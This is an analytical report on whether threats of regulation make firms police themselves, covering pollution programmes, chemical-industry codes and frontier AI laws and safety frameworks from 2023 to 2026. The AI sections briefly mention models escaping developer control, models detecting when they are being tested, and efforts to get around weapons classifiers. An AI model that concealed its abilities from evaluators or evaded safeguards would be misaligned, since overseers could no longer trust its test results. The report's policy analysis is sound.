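*Figures from Innes and Sam, before any adjustment for differences between the companies.*

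Companies that the authorities had recently inspected or punished were more likely to join. Roughly half the companies in the sample joined, and a recent enforcement action raised the chance of joining by about 12 percentage points. After adjusting for size, industry and other differences, Innes and Sam estimated that by 1995 membership had reduced inspections by 26 to 37 per cent, depending on the method, and the likelihood of enforcement action by 44 per cent. The reduction in enforcement may have come partly from the reduction in inspections, because inspectors who visit less often find fewer violations.

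Innes and Sam also estimated that the programme cut members' releases by more than 45 per cent of their 1990 level, much more than the gap of 16.5 percentage points in the unadjusted figures. Their estimate depends on a statistical correction for the companies' choice to join, and it gives more weight to the biggest polluters. They reported that Khanna and Damon (1999) put the reduction below 19 per cent, while Vidovic and Khanna (2007) argued that it disappears after allowing for the general decline in pollution over these years. Innes and Sam allowed for that decline too, but studied a wider range of manufacturers.

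The timing of the estimated effect also raises doubts, because 70 to 85 per cent of it came in 1992, the first full year of the programme. A factory usually needs time to replace a solvent or install new equipment, so some companies may have joined because they had already planned to cut their releases. Alternatively, companies may have made the easiest cuts first, with technical help from the EPA. The table shows that before the programme began, members had reduced their releases proportionally less than non-members. This counts against the common criticism that companies joined because they had already made most of their cuts.

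If Innes and Sam are right, the programme worked mainly because each company could expect fewer inspections of its own plants. This incentive differs from the threat of a law. Only members received the easier treatment, so a company that stayed out had less opportunity to free-ride.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and American chemical companies feared public anger and new laws. By the end of the decade their trade association had adopted Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, safety and dealings with local communities. Every member had to commit to the codes, but in the early years the association relied on advice and peer pressure instead of explicit penalties.

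King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used Toxic Release Inventory data to compare members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with other chemical companies. Members polluted more than other companies in the same lines of business. After the programme began, they improved no faster than non-members, and probably more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that an industry finds it hard to regulate itself without explicit penalties, because companies can join for the reputation and leave the effort to others.

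Companies chose whether to belong to the association, so the comparison might reflect the kind of company that joined rather than the effect of membership. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this in a later study of pollution between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution, weighted by how harmful each chemical was, by about 16 per cent, a worse result for the programme than the earlier study's.

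In a companion study, also from 2013, the same two researchers reached a very different conclusion about accidents, estimating that Responsible Care reduced the likelihood of one at a member's plant by about two thirds. One explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and can injure its own workers, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. Companies therefore had more reason to follow the safety codes than the pollution codes, even without penalties. Nuclear operators had a similar interest in avoiding accidents. But both estimates depend on how well the researchers corrected for companies' choice to join, and the contrast could be misleading if they did so poorly.

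Responsible Care may also have helped companies that did little to cut pollution. Barnett and King (2008) found that an accident at one chemical company hurt the share prices of others less after the industry created the programme. Investors seem to have thought that the programme protected the industry from the consequences of one company's mistakes. This would be reasonable if they expected fewer accidents or less regulation, but a company could benefit from the protection without cutting its own pollution. The association began requiring independent certification of members after the period that the pollution studies cover.

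### Whether firms keep promises to police themselves

Some regulators ask firms to inspect themselves and to report and correct violations, usually in return for lower penalties. The EPA has run such a programme since the 1990s. Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008) described Michael Toffel and Jodi Short's research on the programme. They found that plants which committed to self-policing had fewer accidental toxic releases on average, and that regulators then reduced their scrutiny of those plants. But they found strong evidence of both effects only among plants with clean records, and not among those with a history of violations, where the public had most to gain.

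In a second study, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) examined which industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act, America's main law on air pollution, kept their promises to self-regulate. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors. They were less likely to if they had promised under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

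The finding about explicit threats seems to contradict the idea that threats discipline firms. Short and Toffel argue that firms are more likely to believe in promises they make freely, and that a threat can undermine this motivation. The result could also arise because threats draw promises from reluctant firms, which would otherwise have promised nothing and are less likely to keep their promises. In that case, threats make promises a less reliable sign of how firms will behave, without making any firm behave worse. Under either explanation, regulators need to check promises more carefully when they have obtained them by threatening firms.

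Mendoza, Dekker and Wielhouwer (2020), in *Industry Self-regulation Under Government Intervention*, are more optimistic about what an industry can do by itself. They studied all 8,655 firms that sold or advised on mortgages, insurance and similar products in the Netherlands in 2010. Most belonged to a self-regulatory organisation that had official duties, including reporting members who seriously broke the law. Many also belonged to at least one of 16 trade associations, which had no such duties.

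Mendoza and colleagues counted how many of 12 legal requirements each firm broke. The average was about one. They also counted voluntary steps to improve compliance, such as requesting an audit or attending a workshop. Members of the self-regulatory organisation broke about 10 per cent fewer rules than other firms, after allowing for size and type of business. Members of trade associations took 53 per cent more voluntary steps, and each step was associated with about 5 per cent fewer violations. The researchers concluded that self-regulation may be effective without a high degree of state intervention.

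Their figures give only limited support to this conclusion. The extra steps imply about 2 per cent fewer violations among trade association members, but overall these members did not break fewer rules. When the researchers matched each member with an otherwise identical non-member, they found no significant difference in violations. In the same test, members of the self-regulatory organisation had 0.18 fewer violations each than non-members, a sizeable difference when the average is about one. When the researchers left out firms belonging to both kinds of body, members of either kind had nearly 20 per cent fewer violations than firms belonging to neither, but only about 300 firms belonged to a trade association alone.

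All these firms also answered to the same state regulator, which could fine them or withdraw their licences. The study therefore compares two kinds of industry body working alongside a state regulator, and can't show how either would perform without one. The regulator identified violations from firms' own answers to a questionnaire. It used combinations of answers, which made violations harder to hide, and it could punish false reporting. Mendoza and colleagues acknowledged that they could not prove that membership improved compliance, since more careful firms may have been more likely to join.

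### Why prices respond faster than safety

The clearest evidence that threats work comes from prices. The evidence on pollution and compliance is weaker or more contradictory, partly because prices are unusually easy to change. A manager can approve a lower rate at one meeting, and two card companies announced cuts within days of Bush's remark. Making a factory safer may require new equipment, trained staff and months of testing.

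Compliance can change slowly, as the Dutch data show. Among rules that the regulator checked in both years, each additional violation in 2009 was associated with about 46 per cent more violations in 2010, after allowing for the firm's size and type of business. Mendoza and colleagues pointed out that a firm may need time and money to set up a proper complaints system or obtain a certificate. The credit card threat lasted less than six months, which was long enough to affect a price. But a firm that began a two-year safety project under the same threat would still have been working on it after Congress lost interest.

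A lower price is also visible to everyone, so politicians can tell whether their threat is working, and the firm that cuts its price gets the credit. Competitors can check whether others have kept to an agreed limit, as the drug companies could in 1993. A firm that spends the same money on maintenance or internal checks may get no credit, because outsiders can't tell whether it did the work or only wrote a good report. A threat therefore gives firms a reason to spend on whatever legislators will notice. The oil companies did this when they held prices down more for the type of oil that consumers could see.

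Safety is hard to judge even from results. Suppose each of 100 plants has a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident every year. The industry will have no serious accidents in about 37 per cent of years. If every plant halves its risk, this rises to about 61 per cent. A legislator therefore cannot tell from one year without serious accidents whether the plants have improved, and a researcher would need many years of data to tell.

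Toxic releases fall between these extremes. Companies report them every year, so the EPA could set a target and compare firms, but it relies heavily on the companies' own estimates. Without such reports, a regulator has to send inspectors to find out what firms are doing. Short and Toffel found that inspections helped get companies to follow through on their commitments to police themselves, much as public inspection seems to have improved audits.

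The price studies therefore probably overstate how much a similar threat would improve safety, though the improvement may last longer. A bank can raise its rates as soon as Congress loses interest, but a factory that has replaced a toxic solvent has less reason to change back. Innes and Sam estimate that the reductions members made in 1992 remained in 1995, although the programme produced little further improvement after its first year.

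## Laws facing frontier AI developers, 2023 to 2026

Governments mainly want safety from frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Legislators worry about rare disasters, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control, and outsiders can't easily judge how likely these are. Developers began publishing safety frameworks, their policies for testing for and responding to severe risks, before any law required it. The legal threat behind those frameworks came from different governments and rose and fell several times between 2023 and 2026.

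### White House promises and a revoked order

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test models for dangerous capabilities before release, to include outsiders in the testing, and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Eight more companies joined in September. The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. President Biden said the country would need new laws, but nobody set a deadline or a penalty.

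Biden's Executive Order 14110 followed on 30 October 2023, relying on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations had to notify the Commerce Department, describe how it protected the weights and share the results of its safety tests. The order did not let officials block a model that did badly in those tests. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports but never finalised it, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

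Congress was not close to passing a frontier AI law in either year. The strictest federal rule a developer could expect was therefore a reporting requirement, which the next president could revoke without Congress.

### The bill that Newsom vetoed

The more serious threat in 2024 came from California, where many of the leading developers have their headquarters. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down, to hire outside auditors from 2026, and to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and similar harms. A court could have decided that a company had not been careful enough even if the company's own policy allowed what it did. If a violation caused harm, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power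 used to train the model, and 30 per cent for later violations.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle risks with national security implications. Developers who publish their models' weights feared liability for what others did with modified copies. Anthropic asked for changes, obtained many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owns the developer xAI, supported the bill.

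California's legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out large, expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, which could give the public a false sense of security. He also asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach. Only the veto had spared developers a strict law, and they knew that California was still working on another.

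### What California requires

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed the experts' recommendations and left out the duty of reasonable care. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, calls it a "very light-touch approach" that focuses on transparency. Legislators softened it further during 2025 to satisfy opponents, removing independent audits that would have started in 2030, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raising the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect in January 2026. He described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

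California's SB 53 covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). If the developer's revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, it must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, uses outside assessors and secures its model weights. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models it uses internally.

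Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties, but they too must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The definition of an incident is narrow enough that the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation.

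Only the attorney general can seek the penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only against the large developers. A smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine. For the smallest company that can be fined, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

California leaves the standard of safety to the developer. A company has to explain how it manages catastrophic risk and then follow its own policy, but no official can reject that policy as too weak, whereas the Legal Services Complaints Commissioner could reject the Law Society's plans. A company can weaken its policy if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that promises less is therefore less likely to break the law, although it still must not mislead the public about the risks.

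### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating changes that removed the ban and reduced the penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The changes became law in March 2026. A commentary in the New York Law Journal (2025) called the stakes "modest".

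The final Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses California's definitions, thresholds and list of topics for the framework. It differs mainly in its deadlines and its regulator. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of establishing, or having good reason to believe, that one has occurred. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and large developers fund the office. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, notes that the office can write further reporting and publication rules. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement about its ownership and contacts, though the specific fine for failing to file is only $1,000 a day.

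Both legislatures explained why they no longer relied on voluntary action. In nearly identical passages of the California law and the bill published by the New York State Senate, they acknowledged that the major developers had made safety frameworks an industry practice, but found that not all of them gave the public consistent and sufficient information. The voluntary frameworks did not prevent legislation, but legislators used them as a model.

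Illinois adopted the audit requirement that California had dropped. Its law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. No other state requires this, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The history of American accounting suggests that the audits' value will depend largely on who chooses the auditors and whether they can see the evidence they need.

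### The European Union

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has applied to every maker that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. All of them must document how their models work, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses a "systemic risk", its maker must also test it, protect it from theft, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

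A code of practice, drafted by independent experts for the European Commission and published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Companies that sign it must write a safety framework, decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and send the Commission a report on each model. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

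In Europe the developer still proposes the standard, but the Act requires the developer to reduce the risks as well as describe them, and the Commission can decide that the developer hasn't done enough. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies, and it can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The largest fine for a company with a turnover of $10 billion would be $300 million.

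| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Who has the main safety duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue over $500 million | The same | Makers of models above 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
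| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Who decides what is safe enough | The developer | The developer | The developer, subject to the Commission |

### The attempt to override the states

While the states were writing these laws, Republicans in Washington tried to stop them through preemption, in which federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. The 2025 budget package that would have abolished the American audit regulator also contained a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws. The House passed the package, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. An attempt to add preemption to that year's defence bill also failed.

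President Trump then acted alone, ordering the attorney general on 11 December 2025 to create a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state AI laws.

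None of these measures is a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, believes neither the president nor the Commission has the authority to cancel a state law. A court could still find that a particular law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. But in early December 2026 California's law remained in force, and those of New York and Illinois were due to take effect within weeks.

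Federal pressure may still have influenced the states. Colorado had passed a broader law in 2024 on the use of AI in decisions such as hiring. xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with a weaker one based mainly on giving people notice. The lawsuits don't fully explain the change, since businesses had already persuaded Colorado to delay the law in 2025. Hochul, by contrast, signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order, though in its softened form.

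### What developers spent and argued

OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic spent $720,000, up from $280,000, according to their official disclosures. These sums cover lobbying on all subjects. Election spending was soon much larger. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new political fund, Leading the Future, which started with more than $100 million and favours one national standard over state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

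Leading the Future's initial funds were a hundred times California's maximum fine. Its backers were probably more worried about stricter future laws, or about dozens of states each writing their own, than about the fine.

The second worry is reasonable. A developer usually offers the same model across the country, so one large state can in effect regulate it for everyone, and a company reporting an incident already has to follow different deadlines in California and New York. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 meets a small part of that request by allowing the state to accept an equivalent federal system for reporting incidents. Two trade groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the bill. But New York copied California's definitions,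 which suggests that states can limit the differences themselves.

Anthropic supported SB 53, though it would have preferred a federal law. It argued that without a law, developers would face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. A law addresses this free-riding problem by binding competitors too. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, because it already did most of what the law required.

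### Bills in Congress

Attitudes toward AI risk in Washington changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Until then, according to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Trump administration officials had dismissed the national security risks of AI and concentrated on preempting state laws. By early June the White House had issued an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of frontier models.

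Days later Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year, but House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of large technology companies, said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Bullock considered it the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its preemption of state laws would make it do more harm than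 good.

In July the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would be much stronger than any of the state laws. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three levels of duty:

- Every developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents.
- Those with revenue above $50 million that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would also need a safety framework and an annual independent audit.
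- Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending would have to let a licensed outside body assess continuously whether their models' expected benefits outweighed the catastrophic risk.

A new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so developers could no longer decide entirely for themselves what to promise. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend its development or use, at first for up to 45 days. Most penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, but penalties for defying an emergency order could reach $10 million per day. The theft of model weights would count as an incident even if no one was hurt.

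In exchange, the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. The summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. The new bill won over some critics of the June draft. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Nat Purser called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date.

The bill has not advanced since. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that by mid-September none of the AI bills that passed committee that summer had reached the House floor. All pending bills expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Klaassen, Klonick and Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) suggests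 this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Trahan now wants the bill to override only state laws that are weaker than its own rules. A Democratic majority makes that version more likely to pass Congress, but President Trump could veto it.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a more drastic bill, which is less likely to pass. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

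### Britain's postponed bill

Britain has threatened legislation for longer without producing any. In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. It won the election, but more than two years later it had not introduced a bill, and in September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for one. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, instead proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks. Burnham indicated that these principles should come before a British law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain plans to pursue the agreement during its G20 presidency in 2027.

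## What AI developers' safety frameworks promise and what they have delivered

California and New York let developers decide what is safe enough, so a lot depends on what the companies promise in their safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The companies have since rewritten their frameworks several times, and outsiders have started to check whether the companies follow them.

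### How a safety framework works

In a safety framework, a company promises that if a model becomes able to help cause certain kinds of disaster, the company will have certain protections in place before it goes further. Chemical and biological weapons are a good example because all three companies' frameworks cover them.

The company begins with a threat scenario, such as someone with ordinary scientific training asking a model how to make a weapon. It then sets a capability threshold, the point at which the model's help would make a serious difference. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two thresholds for these weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree make and use a potentially catastrophic weapon. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team developing a new weapon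 could use it in place of one of the world's few leading specialists.

The company then tests the model, for instance by asking it about laboratory work or measuring how much it helps non-experts. A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to bring out the model's abilities. Even then, the score may mislead, because models may increasingly be able to detect when they are being tested.

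A model that crosses a threshold needs safeguards. For the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic promises to screen conversations for dangerous content using programs called classifiers, with exemptions for trusted users. It also pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and it protects the model's weights against theft.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide whether these safeguards are good enough to go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors. The board and the trust have to approve the decision only if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that competitors' models already pose.

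| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threats | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, loss of control |
| Thresholds | One for each threat, but two for weapons | "High" and "Critical" for each threat | "Critical capability levels" |
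| Basis for going ahead | A risk report every three to six months | Safeguards that an internal advisory group has reviewed | A safety case, meaning a written argument that the risk is acceptable |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a deputy | An internal governance body |

*Summarised from the companies' own frameworks, with the date of the version described.*

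All three companies can change their own rules without outside permission, although the European Commission can object if a company's protections fall short of EU law. At Anthropic, the same two executives propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record what has changed.

### The White House and Seoul promises

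The White House commitments of July 2023 came before any of these frameworks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on whether they had kept these commitments, based on what each had published about itself by the end of 2024. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses and whether it reported the results of safety tests.

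The companies averaged 53 per cent, or about 16 points out of 30. OpenAI came first with 25, and Apple, which had joined only in July 2024, came last with 4. The top six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, and each scored at least 60 per cent. On six of the eight commitments, at least one company earned full marks.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) together earned about 8 of a possible 15 points. Some of the eleven mostly used other companies' models and had few weights of their own to protect. Others may have had good security that they preferred not to describe.

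A zero in this study therefore means that the researchers found no public evidence, which doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, since only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly. The scores also have no baseline. OpenAI had hired outside experts to test GPT-4 before it signed, so part of its high score reflects what it was already doing. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, partly to show whether they had changed anything.

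The second set of promises came in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. Missing the deadline had no legal consequence.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

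These very low scores were measured against a demanding standard. Airlines and nuclear operators developed their practices over decades and learned from accidents, while most AI frameworks were a year or two old. A fairer comparison is with what other AI companies had already promised. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median.

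The gap was widest for governance, where the best practices would have scored 75 per cent and the median score was 20 per cent. Most companies did not name a senior executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. Companies can fix these failings without a scientific breakthrough, so technical uncertainty does little to excuse this part of the gap.

Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without a measurable definition and often promised only to "consider" important steps such as a pause. An outsider would struggle to prove that a company had broken such a promise. Stelling and colleagues scored what the companies had written, so a company could behave much better or worse than its score indicates.

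In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed some breaches of its own policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, left out some basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, and not designed one set of tests to establish the safety margin it had promised. It had also replaced some test tasks without updating the policy, though an ambiguous clause may have required an update. Anthropic judged that none of this posed more than minimal risk. The lapses seem minor, but the company resolved some of them by changing the rules. Its new policy doubled the time between rounds of tests to six months and no longer specified the safety margin.

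Governments have continued to ask for voluntary promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord may also carry a threat of regulation, because Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

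### Whether OpenAI's framework guarantees anything

A safety framework can describe many safeguards without requiring anyone to use them. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined the framework OpenAI published in April 2025 in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They sorted its clauses by whether each one allowed, encouraged, requested or demanded an action, and concluded that the framework demanded no safeguards.

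Under OpenAI's safety framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior employees recommends safeguards. The chief executive appoints its members, can reject its recommendations and can make decisions without it, though a board committee oversees these decisions. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so OpenAI could release a model that posed a smaller danger without triggering the framework's safeguards.

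Some of the criticism goes too far. Coggins and colleagues argued that the framework could not require anything, partly because it was only a PDF file. By that standard, no voluntary policy could guarantee a safeguard. They also noted that OpenAI prioritized only 3 of 24 categories of AI risk, but the others include discrimination and environmental harm, which a policy on catastrophes isn't meant to cover.

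They also wrongly described the board's committee as co-led by the chief executive. OpenAI had announced in September 2024 that Sam Altman was leaving the committee and that Zico Kolter, a computer science professor, would chair it. The framework lets the board reverse the chief executive's decisions, so a determined board could enforce the framework.

OpenAI has also applied the framework when it would have been easier not to. In July 2025 it treated a new product, ChatGPT agent, as having "High" biological capability and turned on the corresponding safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. This shows that managers took the policy seriously on that occasion, but the main criticism remains that the chief executive could have decided otherwise.

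California's law has since made large developers' frameworks enforceable, but Stelling and colleagues noted that it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

### How the promises have changed

The most important change since 2023 is that companies have made some promises conditional on what competitors do. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that it might adopt its framework's protections only if other developers adopted similar ones. That April, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and remain more protective than the competitor.

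Anthropic kept its commitment longer than other developers did. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. In February 2026 it replaced this with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

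The company's explanation is essentially a free-riding argument. If one careful developer stops and the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic therefore made three promises that depend on its competitors:

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a model that dramatically speeds up AI research, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
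- If every competitor with such a model has strong protections, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and delay until it can.
- If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these promises requires a developer to delay if a careless competitor is close behind, which is when commercial pressure would be strongest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even then, but does not commit to doing so.

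In return, Anthropic took on new duties to publish a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals. One goal was to build an internal system that could find ways around its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders it paid to do so. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, but it had at least named a deadline and a benchmark in advance.

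Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, criticised the rewrite in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that Anthropic had broken promises many people had relied on for important decisions. Researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research centre, were more sympathetic. They argued in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it was better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company would not follow, but they worried that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

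That honesty came late. A promise to stop requires little of a developer while its models are weak, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as its models became capable enough for the promise to matter. Outsiders could not have known in 2023 which parts of the policy Anthropic would keep when that happened.

### Revisions and legal events

Several revisions came close to a change in the law or in the chance of one.

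| Date | Change to a framework | Legal event |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic doubles the interval between rounds of tests | Governor Newsom had vetoed California's SB 1047 16 days earlier |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind makes protections depend partly on competitors | President Trump had revoked Biden's order two weeks earlier |
| April 2025 | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion as a severe risk and adds its clause on competitors | California was considering a new bill |
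| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from the thieves it promises to guard against at its current level of security | The House voted eight days later to block many state AI laws |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind adds a threshold for manipulation and reviews some internal uses of models | Newsom signed SB 53 a week later |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its unconditional promise | SB 53 had been in force for less than two months |
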